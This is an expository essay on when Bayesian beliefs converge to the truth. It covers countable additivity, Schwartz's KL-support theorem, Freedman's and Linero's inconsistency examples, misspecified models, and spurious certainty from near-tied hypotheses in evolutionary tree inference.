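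Even a prior of one in ten can be impossible to overcome if the agent's probabilities are not countably additive. Countable additivity requires the probability that one of an infinite list of incompatible possibilities is true to equal the sum of their separate probabilities. Suppose the scientist gives "all black" a probability of 0.1, and the probabilities of each possible place for the first exception add up to only 0.5. The remaining 0.4 is assigned to an exception occurring somewhere, but not to any particular place. Observing more black ravens gradually eliminates the 0.5 but none of the 0.4, so the probability of "all black" never rises above 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4), or 0.2. Lin proves that for the probability of "all black" to approach one in the world where it is true, the probabilities of all the separate possibilities, including "all black", must add up to one.

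Hawthorne's theorem does not need countable additivity, but it would not help this scientist. The theorem compares hypotheses two at a time, and black ravens do refute each claim of the form "the first exception is the nth raven". The scientist's problem comes from probability that belongs to none of those claims individually.

### The long-run objection

Philosophers have relied heavily on theorems about what happens as evidence accumulates indefinitely. According to *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity* (2026), they have used these theorems to argue that Bayesianism offers more than consistency among one's beliefs at a given time, and to answer sceptics who doubt that inquiry can find the truth. The usual objection is that nobody has unlimited evidence. Lin calls this the Keynesian worry, after John Maynard Keynes's remark that in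 the long run we are all dead, and cites Rudolf Carnap and Michael Friedman as having raised it.

Lin accepts that a limit theorem alone gives us no right to assume that we are already close to the limit. On this view, convergence matters because it restricts which priors are acceptable now. After seeing an enormous number of ravens, all of them black, an agent should plausibly be nearly certain that all ravens are black, and Bayes' rule ties that later belief to the agent's prior. This is a good reason to reject the infinitesimal prior and the one with the missing 0.4. It does little to separate a prior of one in ten from one in a trillion, because both eventually lead to near-certainty.

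Hawthorne replies that because the theorem gives explicit bounds for finite evidence, there is no need to wait for an infinite long run. Hawthorne refers readers to John Earman's *Bayes or Bust?* (1992) for criticism of the better-known convergence theorems, and notes that Earman does not consider this one.

For two particular hypotheses, I think we should accept this reply, and the waiting-time formula makes it more useful than the theorem's loose bound does. After 500 flips, an agent who began at a million to one against 0.6 should still expect to favour 0.5 by about 42 to 1. It can calculate this before flipping the coin and decide whether 1,260 flips are practical.

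The reply is weaker when the hypotheses are not fixed in advance, because after any number of flips some rivals are still too close to the truth to have been ruled out. If the agent starts from even odds, 1,000 flips of a coin with bias 0.6 are enough on average to reach 99 to 1 against rivals whose bias differs by about 0.05. If it starts from a million to one against the truth, the rivals must differ by nearly 0.1, so the tiny prior roughly doubles the size of the error that the agent cannot yet exclude.

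Finite waiting times also don't guarantee that everyone will agree by any particular date. A thousand flips typically favour 0.6 over 0.5 by about 560 million to one. Someone who started at a billion to one against 0.6 will typically still favour 0.5, despite having followed Bayes' rule perfectly. For any fixed body of evidence that doesn't rule out the rival hypothesis, some positive prior on the truth is small enough to leave the rival favoured. A Bayesian who wants to call such a person unreasonable today has to criticise their prior.

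Keynes also doubted whether the mathematics applies to the world. *A Treatise on Probability*, as quoted in *An attempt at reading Keynes' Treatise on Probability* (2010), holds that we can seldom apply Bernoulli's theorem, the earliest law of large numbers, to a long series of natural events. The 2010 paper suggests that Keynes confuses the distribution of the data given a hypothesis with their distribution when the hypothesis is unknown, which may explain part of his doubt. To someone who does not know a coin's bias, the flips are not independent, since each head makes the next more probable. But the waiting-time formula and Hawthorne's theorem require only that the flips be independent given the bias, which they are.

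But real observations are often dependent even given the hypothesis, for instance when one faulty instrument produces them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends grouping results that depend on one another and treating each group as a single large observation. The theorem then still applies, but the agent needs more observations. If the agent received ten identical reports of each coin flip, overcoming a million-to-one prior against 0.6 would take about 6,860 reports, but an agent that treated the reports as independent flips would think 686 were enough.

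## Does zero probability on the exact truth always prevent learning?

Assigning zero probability to the exact truth does not always prevent learning. A uniform prior over a coin's bias gives each exact value probability zero, but it gives every interval of values a positive probability, which evidence can raise.

Szabó and van der Vaart (2023), in *Bayesian Statistics*, give the posterior for this prior, which is the case Thomas Bayes himself worked out. After x heads in n flips, the posterior density at bias θ is proportional to θˣ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˣ. This is the beta distribution with parameters x + 1 and n − x + 1. If 60 per cent of the flips are heads, the figures are:

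| Flips | Posterior | Standard deviation | Middle 95 per cent of the posterior | Probability that the bias is more than 0.05 from 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Beta(61, 41) | 0.048 | 0.50 to 0.69 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | Beta(601, 401) | 0.015 | 0.57 to 0.63 | 0.0012 |
| 10,000 | Beta(6001, 4001) | 0.0049 | 0.590 to 0.610 | 3 × 10⁻²⁴ |

According to Diaconis and Freedman's *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (1986), the posterior for a coin's bias concentrates on the true value if and only if the prior gives positive probability to every open interval around it. A prior can meet this condition while giving the true value itself zero probability. Suppose the agent gives positive probability to every ratio of whole numbers between 0 and 1 and none to anything else, while the true bias is 1/√2, which is not such a ratio. Every hypothesis the agent considers is false, and the probability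 of each one tends to zero. The agent's beliefs still concentrate around 1/√2, because every interval around it contains ratios with positive probability. A fixed discrete prior that gives the truth no probability is therefore inconsistent only if it leaves a gap around the truth, as any finite list of biases does, although the textbook chapter *Bayes Procedures* states that all such priors are inconsistent.

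### Schwartz's theorem

When there are infinitely many possible outcomes, it matters how we measure closeness to the truth. Schwartz (1965), in *On Bayes Procedures*, found that KL divergence is a suitable measure. As Kleijn and Zhao (2019), in *Criteria for posterior consistency and convergence at a rate*, state the condition, the prior must satisfy

P(all q with D(p*||q) < δ) > 0 for every δ > 0.

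The truth p* is in the prior's KL support if, for every ε > 0, the prior gives positive probability to the set of distributions within KL divergence ε of p*. This can hold even if p* itself has probability zero. The uniform prior on a coin's bias meets this condition because the biases within any such divergence of the truth form an interval of positive length, which has positive probability under the prior.

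Schwartz also requires a test that uses the data to decide between p* and the hypotheses outside a given neighbourhood of it. The test's probability of error must go to zero both under p* and uniformly over the distant hypotheses. For a coin with bias 0.6 and alternatives at least 0.05 away, the test can accept 0.6 whenever the proportion of heads is within 0.025 of it. If both conditions hold, the posterior probability of the neighbourhood goes to one on almost every run of data from p*.

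To see why, let V be the set of hypotheses outside the neighbourhood, and let Rₙ(q) be the likelihood of q after n observations divided by the likelihood of p*. Then

P(V|x₁…xₙ) = ∫ᵥ Rₙ(q) dP(q) / ∫ Rₙ(q) dP(q),

where the integral in the numerator covers only V and the one in the denominator covers every hypothesis. The denominator is the evidence, meaning the probability that the agent's whole prior gave to the data, relative to the probability under p*. The proof shows that the numerator shrinks faster than the evidence.

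The KL condition keeps the evidence from shrinking too fast. For any small ε, the hypotheses with divergence below ε together have positive prior probability, and by the law of large numbers Rₙ for each of them eventually stays above e^(−εn). The time this takes varies across hypotheses, but Fatou's lemma, a standard result about integrals, implies that the evidence as a whole eventually stays above e^(−2εn).

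The numerator is harder to bound, because the average of Rₙ(q) over runs may stay at one for ever, as it did for the two coins. The test gets around this by setting aside the rare runs on which it wrongly rejects p*. The remaining runs contribute

Σ p*(x) × q(x)/p*(x) = Σ q(x)

to the average, where both sums cover the data on which the test accepts p*. The right-hand side is the probability that the test wrongly accepts p* when q is true. Schwartz shows that we can make this error exponentially small, at most e^(−cn) for some positive c, by splitting the data into blocks, testing each block separately and averaging the verdicts. On almost every run the numerator then eventually stays below e^(−cn/2).

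The posterior probability of V is therefore at most e^(−(c/2 − 2ε)n) in the long run. The constant c depends on the neighbourhood but not on ε, so choosing ε < c/4 makes the exponent negative. This step requires the prior to give positive probability to the set of distributions within divergence ε of the truth, for every ε > 0.

The condition sets no minimum for that probability. Suppose an agent gives a prior probability of one in a million to a coin's chance of heads being between 0.55 and 0.65, spread evenly over that range, and spreads the rest evenly over the values outside it. If 60 per cent of flips are heads, the agent gives the range even odds after about 1,900 flips.

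### What large hypothesis spaces require

Whether suitable tests exist depends on how "neighbourhood" is defined. In the weak sense, two distributions are close if they give similar averages for some finite list of bounded continuous functions. Kleijn (2016), in *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits*, notes that tests for weak neighbourhoods always exist when observations are independent, so the KL condition is enough for learning in this sense.

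Estimating a whole density curve usually requires a stronger measure of closeness, such as Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of two densities at every point. Suitable tests may then not exist, because a large space can contain too many distant hypotheses that happen to fit the data. The agent that gave half its prior to a fair coin and half to individual sequences of heads and tails had this problem in an extreme form. It satisfied the KL condition because it gave the truth probability one half. But any test that accepts the fair coin after most sequences must also accept it, wrongly, when one of those sequences was certain to occur.

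Kleijn and Zhao explain that Schwartz's theorem for such distances requires finitely many small Hellinger balls to cover the hypothesis space. Andrew Barron's version lets the covered part grow with the amount of data, provided that the prior probability of the uncovered part falls exponentially. Stephen Walker's version allows infinitely many balls but requires a certain sum based on their prior probabilities to be finite. These conditions limit how much probability the agent can give to very complicated hypotheses. *Frequentist Consistency of Bayesian Procedures* (2008) points out that other methods usually converge under the same assumptions, so convergence under them is not a special advantage of Bayesian methods.

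### Two speeds of learning

In the table, the standard deviation falls only tenfold between 100 and 10,000 flips, while the probability of being more than 0.05 from 0.6 falls by a factor of about 10²³. Both follow from the posterior density, which at a small distance d from 0.6 is about exp(−nd²/0.48) times its value at 0.6. For a fixed d, this ratio falls exponentially with n. At a distance of 0.05, the exact rate is 0.0051 nats per flip, the divergence of the hypothesis 0.55. But nd² stays roughly constant at the edges of the interval that holds 95 per cent of the agent's belief, so the interval's width shrinks like 1/√n and halves when the number of flips quadruples.

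The Bernstein-von Mises theorem extends this result to regular models with finitely many parameters. *Bayes Procedures* gives a version that requires the likelihood to depend smoothly on the parameters, suitable tests to exist, and the prior density to be continuous and positive at the truth. The posterior then approaches a normal distribution whose width shrinks like 1/√n and does not depend on the prior.

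A prior whose density falls rapidly to zero near the truth can slow learning. Suppose the prior density at distance d from 0.6 is proportional to exp(−1/d). Every interval around 0.6 still has positive probability, so the agent is consistent. After n flips, 60 per cent of them heads, its posterior density peaks approximately where 1/d + nd²/0.48 is smallest, at d = (0.24/n)^(1/3). After 10,000 flips, this agent thinks the bias is around 0.57 or 0.63, while the agent with the uniform prior is nearly certain that it is within 0.01 of 0.6.

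Learning can also be faster than 1/√n. Suppose each observation is equally likely to fall anywhere in an interval of length one, and the agent doesn't know where the interval starts. A hypothesis that is wrong about the start by any amount rules out some possible observations, so its KL divergence is infinite. No prior can meet Schwartz's condition for every possible starting point. Yet after n observations, the starting points consistent with the data span an average length of 2/(n + 1), or about 0.0002 after 10,000 observations. Kleijn uses a more general version of this example to show that the KL condition is sufficient for consistency but not necessary.

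### Priors that look open-minded and fail

An agent can give positive probability to every weak neighbourhood of the truth and still become certain of something false. Freedman's *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case* (1963) gives the classic example. The observations come from a geometric distribution with parameter 1/4, the distribution of the number of attempts needed for one success when each attempt has a 1/4 chance. The prior gives positive probability to every weak neighbourhood of this distribution, but with probability 1 the posterior converges to the geometric distribution with parameter 3/4.

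A simple prior gives the same result. For each k, let hypothesis k be the true distribution restricted to the outcomes 1 to k, with its probabilities rescaled to add up to one. Give these hypotheses prior probabilities of 1/4, 1/16, 1/256 and so on, each the square of the one before. The remaining probability, about 0.68, goes to the geometric distribution with parameter 3/4. Hypothesis k gets arbitrarily close to the truth as k grows, so the truth is in the support. But each hypothesis k has infinite KL divergence from the truth, because it gives zero probability to outcomes above k, and one of these will eventually occur and refute it.

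In 1,000 observations the largest outcome is typically about 26. Apart from the false geometric distribution, the hypotheses that allow an outcome this large had a total prior probability of about one in 2 to the power of 67 million. The geometric distribution has a divergence of 2.2 nats, so its likelihood is typically lower than the truth's by a factor of only about 2 to the power of 3,170. The agent therefore becomes more certain of the geometric distribution as the data accumulate. Schwartz's condition fails here because no hypothesis in the prior has a divergence below 2.2 nats.

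Freedman later showed that such failures are typical in a topological sense. When there are infinitely many outcomes, the consistent pairs of a truth and a prior form a "first category" set, meaning one that is topologically negligible. Kleijn concludes only that consistency needs a further condition on the prior, and notes that Schwartz's condition had already appeared by then. Kleijn's conclusion seems right, since people don't choose priors at random from a topological space.

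Bayesians usually replied to the 1963 example that nobody would use such a prior, so Freedman and Diaconis (1983), in *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case*, looked at more natural ones. They started with a kind of prior on distributions over the whole numbers that is always consistent, and found that moving some of its probability to a single distribution can make it inconsistent. Statisticians use similar mixtures to test whether a particular hypothesis is exactly true. Putting extra probability on "exactly fair" doesn't make the prior inconsistent for a coin, which has only two outcomes, but a similar change can when there are infinitely many outcomes.

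In Diaconis and Freedman's 1986 example, an agent estimates the centre of a symmetric distribution. The agent has a normal prior for the centre and, for the errors around it, a Dirichlet process prior, a standard prior over whole distributions. The agent initially guesses that the errors follow a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails. With continuous data, the agent in effect keeps treating the errors as Cauchy. If most errors are close to +2 or −2, the Cauchy likelihood is highest for a centre near +√3 or −√3, although the true centre is 0. The agent's estimate swings between these two values for ever, whereas the sample mean would converge to the true centre.

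### How a Dirichlet prior can overrule the data

Linero (2026), in *A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency*, describes a simpler failure and reports having encountered it as a reviewer. An agent wants to learn an unknown continuous distribution and starts with a wrong guess, H. It uses a Dirichlet process prior centred on H, where α sets how many observations the guess counts for. After N observations, the agent's estimate gives weight α/(α + N) to the guess and N/(α + N) to the observed frequencies. If α is fixed, the weight on the guess goes to zero as N grows, and the agent learns the truth.

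Now suppose the agent is unsure how much to trust its guess, so it puts a prior on α and learns α from the data as well. Every distribution that a Dirichlet process generates is discrete, so the agent expects some observations to repeat exactly. The probability of no repeats among N observations is

α/α × α/(α + 1) × … × α/(α + N − 1),

which rises with α. For 100 observations it is about 10⁻¹⁵⁸ if α is 1 and 0.61 if α is 10,000. Continuous data never repeat, so the agent takes every new observation as evidence for a larger α, and a larger α means more trust in the guess.

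The outcome depends on how quickly the prior on α falls off. With an exponential prior of mean 1, α grows in proportion to N, and the agent's beliefs converge to a mixture with about 32 per cent of its weight on H. With a half-Cauchy prior, which falls off much more slowly, α grows like N²/4 and the agent ends up certain of its original guess. A half-normal prior falls off fast enough for α to grow only like √N, and the agent learns the truth.

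If H covers the whole line, all these priors give positive probability to every weak neighbourhood of the truth, because a discrete distribution with enough closely spaced points can approximate any smooth curve. But a discrete distribution puts all its probability on countably many values, and a continuous distribution gives those values zero probability. Every hypothesis the prior can generate therefore has infinite KL divergence from the truth, and every KL neighbourhood of the truth has prior probability zero. The half-normal and half-Cauchy priors violate Schwartz's condition equally, so we can't tell from the violation alone which of these agents will fail.

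## Where do beliefs settle when everything near the truth is excluded?

In Linero's example every hypothesis was infinitely far from the truth in KL divergence, so none was closest. When some hypotheses have finite divergence, the agent's eventual beliefs are usually easier to predict. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior concentrates on the KL minimisers, the closest hypotheses in the support. There may be one or several, and they depend on the true distribution and the support, but not on how the prior divides its probability within the support.

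Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6, but the agent considers only 0.5 and 0.8 possible and gives them equal prior probability. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution is 0.0201 nats per flip for 0.5 and 0.1047 for 0.8, so the log-odds on 0.5 against 0.8 rise by an average of 0.0845 per flip. After 100 flips with 60 heads, the agent gives odds of about 4,700 to 1 that the coin is fair, because 0.8 fits the flips much worse than 0.5 does. If the agent had also allowed 0.6, the same flips would have favoured 0.6 over 0.5 by 7.5 to 1.

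A dogmatic agent can become more certain than an open-minded one. Suppose an agent spreads its prior evenly between 0 and 0.5 and rules out everything above. After 1,000 flips with 600 heads, 95 per cent of its belief lies between 0.493 and 0.5. For the agent with a uniform prior over all biases, the range is about eight times as wide, from 0.57 to 0.63. The dogmatic agent's range is narrower because its best-fitting hypothesis is at the edge of its support, and the fit would keep improving beyond that edge. Excess divergence therefore grows in proportion to the distance below 0.5, whereas around 0.6 it grows only with the square of the distance. As a result, the dogmatic agent's range shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n.

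### How fast beliefs gather

*Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* gives general conditions for the posterior to concentrate at a rate εₙ, which shrinks as the number of observations n grows. This means that nearly all the posterior probability lies within a distance of order εₙ from the closest hypothesis. Roughly, the prior must give the hypotheses with excess divergence below εₙ² a total probability of at least exp(−Lnεₙ²), for some constant L. It must also be possible to cover the distant hypotheses with at most exp(nεₙ²) sets, each of which the data can distinguish from the closest hypothesis.

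These are counterparts of the two conditions in Schwartz's theorem, with the closest hypothesis in place of the truth. For mixtures of normal curves with a Dirichlet process prior, they give a rate of log n/√n. In smooth models with finitely many parameters, they give a rate slightly slower than the familiar 1/√n, which the paper obtains from a second theorem with a modified condition on the prior. The closest hypothesis may be right about what matters to the agent. For example, an agent who wrongly assumes normal errors can still learn the true regression curve.

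The proof is harder than when the support contains the truth, because a useful fact no longer holds. The odds on a false hypothesis against the true one average one over all runs. But if the coin's bias is 0.6, each flip multiplies the odds on 0.8 against 0.5 by an average of

0.6 × (0.8/0.5) + 0.4 × (0.2/0.5) = 0.96 + 0.16 = 1.12.

The average odds on the worse hypothesis, 0.8, grow by 12 per cent per flip, even though on a typical run they fall by about 8 per cent. The proof therefore averages a fractional power of the odds, which gives less weight to rare runs with enormous odds. Here the average square root still grows by 1.2 per cent per flip, but the average fifth root falls by 0.8 per cent. The fifth root is above one whenever 0.8 is ahead, so the probability that 0.8 is ahead after n flips is at most about 0.992ⁿ, or roughly one in 2,600 after 1,000 flips. The actual probability is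 about one in 25,000.

These problems do not arise when the set of hypotheses is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. The closest hypothesis is then unique, and the average odds on any other hypothesis against it never grow. The biases from 0 to 0.5 form a convex set, but the pair 0.5 and 0.8 does not, because it leaves out the biases in between, including the true one.

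### Observations that depend on one another

Berk's theorem assumes independent observations. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* extends the result to data with complicated dependencies, using a divergence rate. This rate is the limit, as observations accumulate, of the expected log-likelihood ratio in favour of the truth over a hypothesis, divided by the number of observations. The extension mainly requires the actual log-likelihood ratio per observation to converge to this rate on almost every run. Under some further conditions, the posterior density at each hypothesis shrinks exponentially at its excess divergence rate, just as with coins. The result grew out of an analogy with natural selection, in which hypotheses correspond to competing types of organism and likelihood to fitness.

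The paper's example is a source of zeros and ones called the even process. At each step, the source produces either a single zero or a pair of ones, with equal probability, so blocks of ones always have an even length. The agent's hypotheses are Markov chains, which predict the next digit from the last k digits, for some finite k. All of them are wrong, because the next digit depends on whether the number of ones so far in the block is odd or even, and the agent can't tell this from the last k digits when they are all ones.

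An agent that allows only k = 1 settles on the chain in which the next digit is zero with probability 1/2 after a zero and 1/4 after a one. This chain is 0.144 nats per digit from the truth. The closest chain with k = 2 is 0.087 nats per digit away, and the closest with k = 3 is 0.072. An agent that allows every finite k has no closest hypothesis, because a chain with a longer memory can always get closer. If the agent's prior meets the conditions, its belief keeps moving to chains with longer memories and the divergence rate tends to zero.

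The conditions concern both the prior and the source of the data. With these methods, at least, no condition on the prior alone guarantees convergence when the hypotheses are wrong, so the agent can't check that its beliefs will settle without knowing something about the source.

### A bound for every sequence of data

Berk's theorem also doesn't say how fast beliefs settle, even for coins. It describes only the limit, on almost every run from a fixed true distribution. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2023), in *Pathwise concentration bounds for Bayesian beliefs*, prove a bound that holds for every possible sequence of data, however the data arose. This is especially useful to economists when an agent's own actions affect what it observes. The main version assumes that there are finitely many possible outcomes and that the observations are independent under each of the agent's hypotheses.

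The bound compares hypotheses with the observed frequencies instead of the truth. Let fₜ be the distribution that gives each outcome its share of the first t observations. The log-likelihood of a hypothesis q is then

−t × D(fₜ||q) + a term that is the same for every hypothesis.

The hypothesis with the highest likelihood is therefore the one closest to fₜ in KL divergence, even if someone chose the data by hand.

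The prior must satisfy a condition called positivity on the support, which means that for some positive function φ, the prior gives a probability of at least φ(r) to the hypotheses within distance r of any hypothesis in the support. Diaconis and Freedman proved a similar bound in 1990, but their condition applied to all distributions over the outcomes, which ruled out dogmatic priors. Fudenberg and his co-authors require nothing of the prior outside its support. Any prior on finitely many hypotheses meets their condition, with φ equal to the smallest prior probability. The uniform prior on biases between 0 and 0.5 also meets it.

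Now choose any ε and α between 0 and 1. The theorem concerns the hypotheses whose divergence from fₜ exceeds the smallest available by more than ε. Their total posterior probability is at most

(1/A) × exp(−αεt),

where A is a positive constant that does not depend on t or on the data, provided some hypothesis in the support allows what the agent has seen. Setting α closer to 1 gives a faster rate but may make A smaller.

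For the agent who allows 0.5 and 0.8 with equal probability, A is 1/2 for any choice of α. If 60 of the first 100 flips are heads, the excess divergence of 0.8 is 0.0845 nats. With α close to 1, the bound on its posterior probability is about 2 × exp(−8.45), or 0.0004, which is only twice the exact value of 0.0002. If the agent had started at a million to one against 0.5, A would be about one in a million and the bound would be 500,000 times higher, but it would shrink at the same rate.

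The proof starts from the posterior odds between the hypotheses that fit within ε of the best and all the others. These odds are a ratio of two integrals of exp(−t × D(fₜ||q)) over the prior. Write m for the smallest divergence from fₜ in the support. Every hypothesis in the denominator has a divergence above m + ε, so the denominator is at most exp(−t(m + ε)). For the numerator, take a hypothesis at or near the minimum and a small ball around it. KL divergence changes gradually from one hypothesis to the next, so the whole ball has divergence below m + κ for some κ smaller than ε. By positivity, the ball has at least some minimum prior probability, φ(r). The numerator is therefore at least φ(r) × exp(−t(m + κ)), and dividing gives odds of at least

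φ(r) × exp((ε − κ)t).

The difficult step is finding a single constant that works for all data. KL divergence can change steeply around a hypothesis that gives almost no probability to an outcome that has occurred, so the ball around that hypothesis would have to be tiny. Fudenberg and his co-authors show that another hypothesis nearby always fits almost as well and avoids this problem.

Fudenberg and colleagues also derive a rate of convergence for Berk's theorem by combining this bound with the fact that observed frequencies rarely stray far from the true ones. For any distance from the KL minimisers, there is a positive number K such that, after t observations, the agent gives the hypotheses beyond that distance a total probability of at most exp(−Kt). The chance that this fails also shrinks like exp(−Kt).

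With infinitely many outcomes, a single bound that holds for every sequence may be impossible. If an agent thinks the mean of a normal distribution could be any real number, its prior gives arbitrarily little probability to neighbourhoods of extreme means, so no fixed number of observations can outweigh the prior for every possible mean.

### Close in fit, far apart in content

By the theorem, beliefs gather on hypotheses that fit almost as well as the best one, but these need not resemble it. Suppose an agent gives probability 1/2 each to biases towards heads of 1/4 and 3/4, and the coin lands heads, tails, heads, tails, and so on for ever. After any odd number of flips there is one more head than tails, so 3/4 is the only KL minimiser for the observed frequencies, but the odds on it are always 3 to 1. The next tail brings them back to even. The divergence for 1/4 exceeds that for 3/4 by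 ln 3 divided by the number of flips, which is 0.011 after 101 flips. For any fixed ε, both hypotheses eventually fit within ε of the best, and the theorem does not determine how belief divides between them.

An agent who allows a whole interval of biases avoids this. A bias at distance d from the best one has an excess divergence of at least d²/2, so a bias that fits almost as well as the best one must be close to it. The agent's beliefs therefore gather around the best bias, and by the same bound, the probability they give to biases more than any fixed distance away shrinks exponentially.

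### Ties between wrong hypotheses

If the data are flips of a fair coin instead of the alternating sequence, they favour neither 1/4 nor 3/4 on average, because both hypotheses have a divergence of 0.144 nats. Each head multiplies the odds on 3/4 by three and each tail divides them by three, so the log-odds follow a random walk, moving up or down by ln 3 (about 1.1) with equal probability.

These steps don't cancel out closely enough to keep the agent undecided. A surplus of 10 heads gives odds of 3¹⁰, or 59,049 to 1, in favour of one of two equally wrong hypotheses. After 100 flips, 37 per cent of runs have a surplus of at least 10 heads or 10 tails. After 10,000 flips, the standard deviation of the surplus is 100, and a surplus that large gives odds with 48 digits. The surplus is a random walk that, with probability one, returns to zero infinitely often. The agent will therefore alternate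 forever between being practically certain that the coin favours heads and being practically certain that it favours tails.

Berk had already given an example in which beliefs never settle on one of several KL minimisers. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* also covers ties, and shows that the posterior gathers near the set of minimisers as a whole. Its example is an agent who thinks the mean of a normal distribution is at most −1 or at least 1, when it is 0. The paper calls this case somewhat artificial, and an exact tie probably is. But nearly tied hypotheses can behave like tied ones for a very long time, and this seems to happen in practice.

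### Spurious certainty about evolutionary trees

Biologists often use Bayesian methods to work out from DNA how species are related, treating each possible family tree as a hypothesis. The posterior probabilities tend to be suspiciously high. The first such calculation used 739 DNA sites from five species of great apes and gave one tree a probability of 0.9999. Later studies have sometimes given very high probabilities to conflicting trees for the same species, depending on the evolutionary model or on which other species the biologists included.

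Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, suggest that near ties between wrong hypotheses are a major cause of unwarranted certainty. In their first example, a coin is fair, but the agent considers only the hypotheses that its chance of heads is 0.4 or 0.6. The agent gives both hypotheses a probability between 1 and 99 per cent only if the number of heads is within 5 of half the flips. This happens in 27 per cent of datasets with 1,000 flips but in only 0.9 per cent of datasets with a million. More data make the agent more certain, even though neither hypothesis is better than the other.

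They then replace 0.4 with 0.42, which is slightly closer to the truth than 0.6, so beliefs must eventually settle on it. After 1,000 flips, 14.8 per cent of datasets still give the worse hypothesis, 0.6, a probability above 99 per cent. If 0.42 were true, the 1/k bound on misleading evidence would limit this to about 1 per cent of datasets. The bound fails here because each flip multiplies the likelihood ratio of 0.6 to 0.42 by an average of 1.059 instead of one. The chance of such strong support for 0.6 stays above 1 per cent from 36 flips to 11,611.

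This requires more than both hypotheses being wrong. If the agent compares 0.4 with 0.42, which err in the same direction, it settles on 0.42, the less wrong hypothesis, without any such episodes. Almost any run of a fair coin favours 0.42 over 0.4, whereas a small surplus of heads or tails matters a great deal when the hypotheses err in opposite directions.

Yang and Zhu simulated DNA from four species that had all split from one another at the same moment, a pattern called a star tree. They then computed probabilities for the three trees that split the species into two pairs, and gave the star tree zero probability. Their evolutionary model was also deliberately wrong, as models surely are in real studies, because it assumed that all DNA sites changed at the same rate when some in the simulation changed faster than others. The three trees were equally wrong by symmetry, but theory predicts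 that in a large enough dataset one of them, picked by chance, will have nearly all the probability. In the simulations, the share of datasets in which one tree had a probability above 99 per cent rose from 8 per cent for the shortest DNA sequences to 97 per cent for the longest.

Each tree has an internal branch that separates one pair of species from the other. The mistake about rates matters because it makes each tree fit best when this branch has a small positive length, so the three trees make different predictions. In simpler simulations with three species, each tree fits best when the internal branch has zero length, which turns all of them into the same star tree. The trees' probabilities still vary unpredictably from one dataset to the next, but they don't all go to zero or one.

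Another simulation is closer to what biologists face because one of the three trees was true. That tree had a very short internal branch, with 0.002 expected changes per site, and the analysis again assumed a single rate. With 10,000 sites, someone using a 1 per cent threshold would have rejected the true tree in 25.0 per cent of datasets and accepted a wrong one in 16.6 per cent. The analysis eventually favours the true tree, but error rates were too high over a range wider than 1,000 to 100,000 sites.

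These simulations show that near ties can produce spurious certainty, but not how much of the certainty in real studies comes from them. A rival explanation is that neighbouring DNA sites affect one another, so treating them as independent exaggerates the evidence. Yang and Zhu reply that this should make probabilities more extreme in protein-coding genes, but they are more extreme in noncoding DNA. I find this reply only moderately persuasive because noncoding DNA also changes faster and so carries more information per site, which could by itself make the probabilities more extreme.

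### How common is the problem?

*Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors* (Huggins and Miller, 2020) gives a formula for how often an agent favours the worse of two nearly tied hypotheses. Let η be the expected log-odds on the better hypothesis, divided by their standard deviation. In large datasets, the agent becomes practically certain of the better hypothesis with probability Φ(η), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and practically certain of the worse one otherwise. For an exact tie, η is zero, so the agent favours each hypothesis half the time. If the two hypotheses put the probability of heads at 0.42 and 0.6, and the coin is fair, η is about 0.65 after 1,000 flips, so roughly 26 per cent of datasets favour 0.6.

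Huggins and Miller also study an agent that resamples its data many times, with replacement, and averages the posteriors from the resampled datasets. If each resampled dataset is as large as the original, the averaged probability in a tie is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and one. If the resampled datasets are suitably smaller, the averaged probability tends to one half, which is what most people would want, but the agent is then slightly less certain when one of the hypotheses is true.

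Resampling can also show how fragile a published result is. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (Oelrich, Ding and colleagues, 2020) resampled the data behind a well-known comparison of nine versions of an economic model widely used by central banks. The original data gave one version a probability of 0.99. In 35 per cent of 1,000 resampled datasets, some version had a probability above 0.99, and five different versions did so at least once. In a study of how the brain processes speech, the published probability that sound enters the network through one particular region was 1.00 to two decimal places, but some resampled datasets gave just as high a probability to a different region.

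To find out when this happens, Oelrich and colleagues calculated how much the log-odds between two linear regression models vary from one dataset to another. The log-odds vary more when the models approximate the truth in very different ways, when each has a lot of flexibility that the other lacks, and when they underestimate the noise in the data. The coin hypotheses 0.4 and 0.42 are safe because, like similar regression models, they approximate the truth in nearly the same way. An agent who considers only a few widely separated hypotheses is at much greater risk.

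### When the best explanations make the same predictions

Sometimes two explanations fit equally well because they imply the same distribution of data. If the agent considers only these two hypotheses, their odds stay at the prior value forever. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* shows that if the agent instead has a continuous range of hypotheses, belief moves towards the explanation surrounded by more hypotheses that fit almost as well.

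The paper's main example is a worker who wants to explain a disappointing career. Her ability q and her circumstances c each lie between 0 and 1, and d is a fixed threshold between them. She observes two measures of her success, each with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. In her model their means are q(c − d) and q(q − c), but in fact both means are zero. The KL divergence of a pair (q, c) is

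½q² × [(c − d)² + (q − c)²].

This is zero if either her ability is zero, whatever her circumstances, or her ability and circumstances both equal d. The paper calls the first case self-blame and the second circumstance-blame, because in the second she has real ability, but her circumstances cancel it out.

After t observations, the likelihood of a pair has fallen by a factor of roughly exp(t × its divergence), relative to a perfect fit. Only pairs with a divergence below about 1/t keep much of their probability. These pairs form a strip around the line q = 0 and a disc around the point where q and c both equal d. The strip's width and the disc's radius both shrink like 1/√t, so the strip's area shrinks like 1/√t and the disc's like 1/t. The odds on self-blame therefore grow like √t.

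In general, the volume of nearby parameters with excess divergence below ε shrinks like ε^λ as ε goes to zero, where λ is the local learning coefficient. λ is 1/2 for self-blame and 1 for circumstance-blame. Under the paper's assumptions, which include a smooth prior density that is positive everywhere, the posterior concentrates on the best-fitting parameters with the smallest λ. Between two best-fitting explanations, the odds in favor of the one with the smaller λ grow like t raised to the difference between their coefficients, apart from logarithmic factors.

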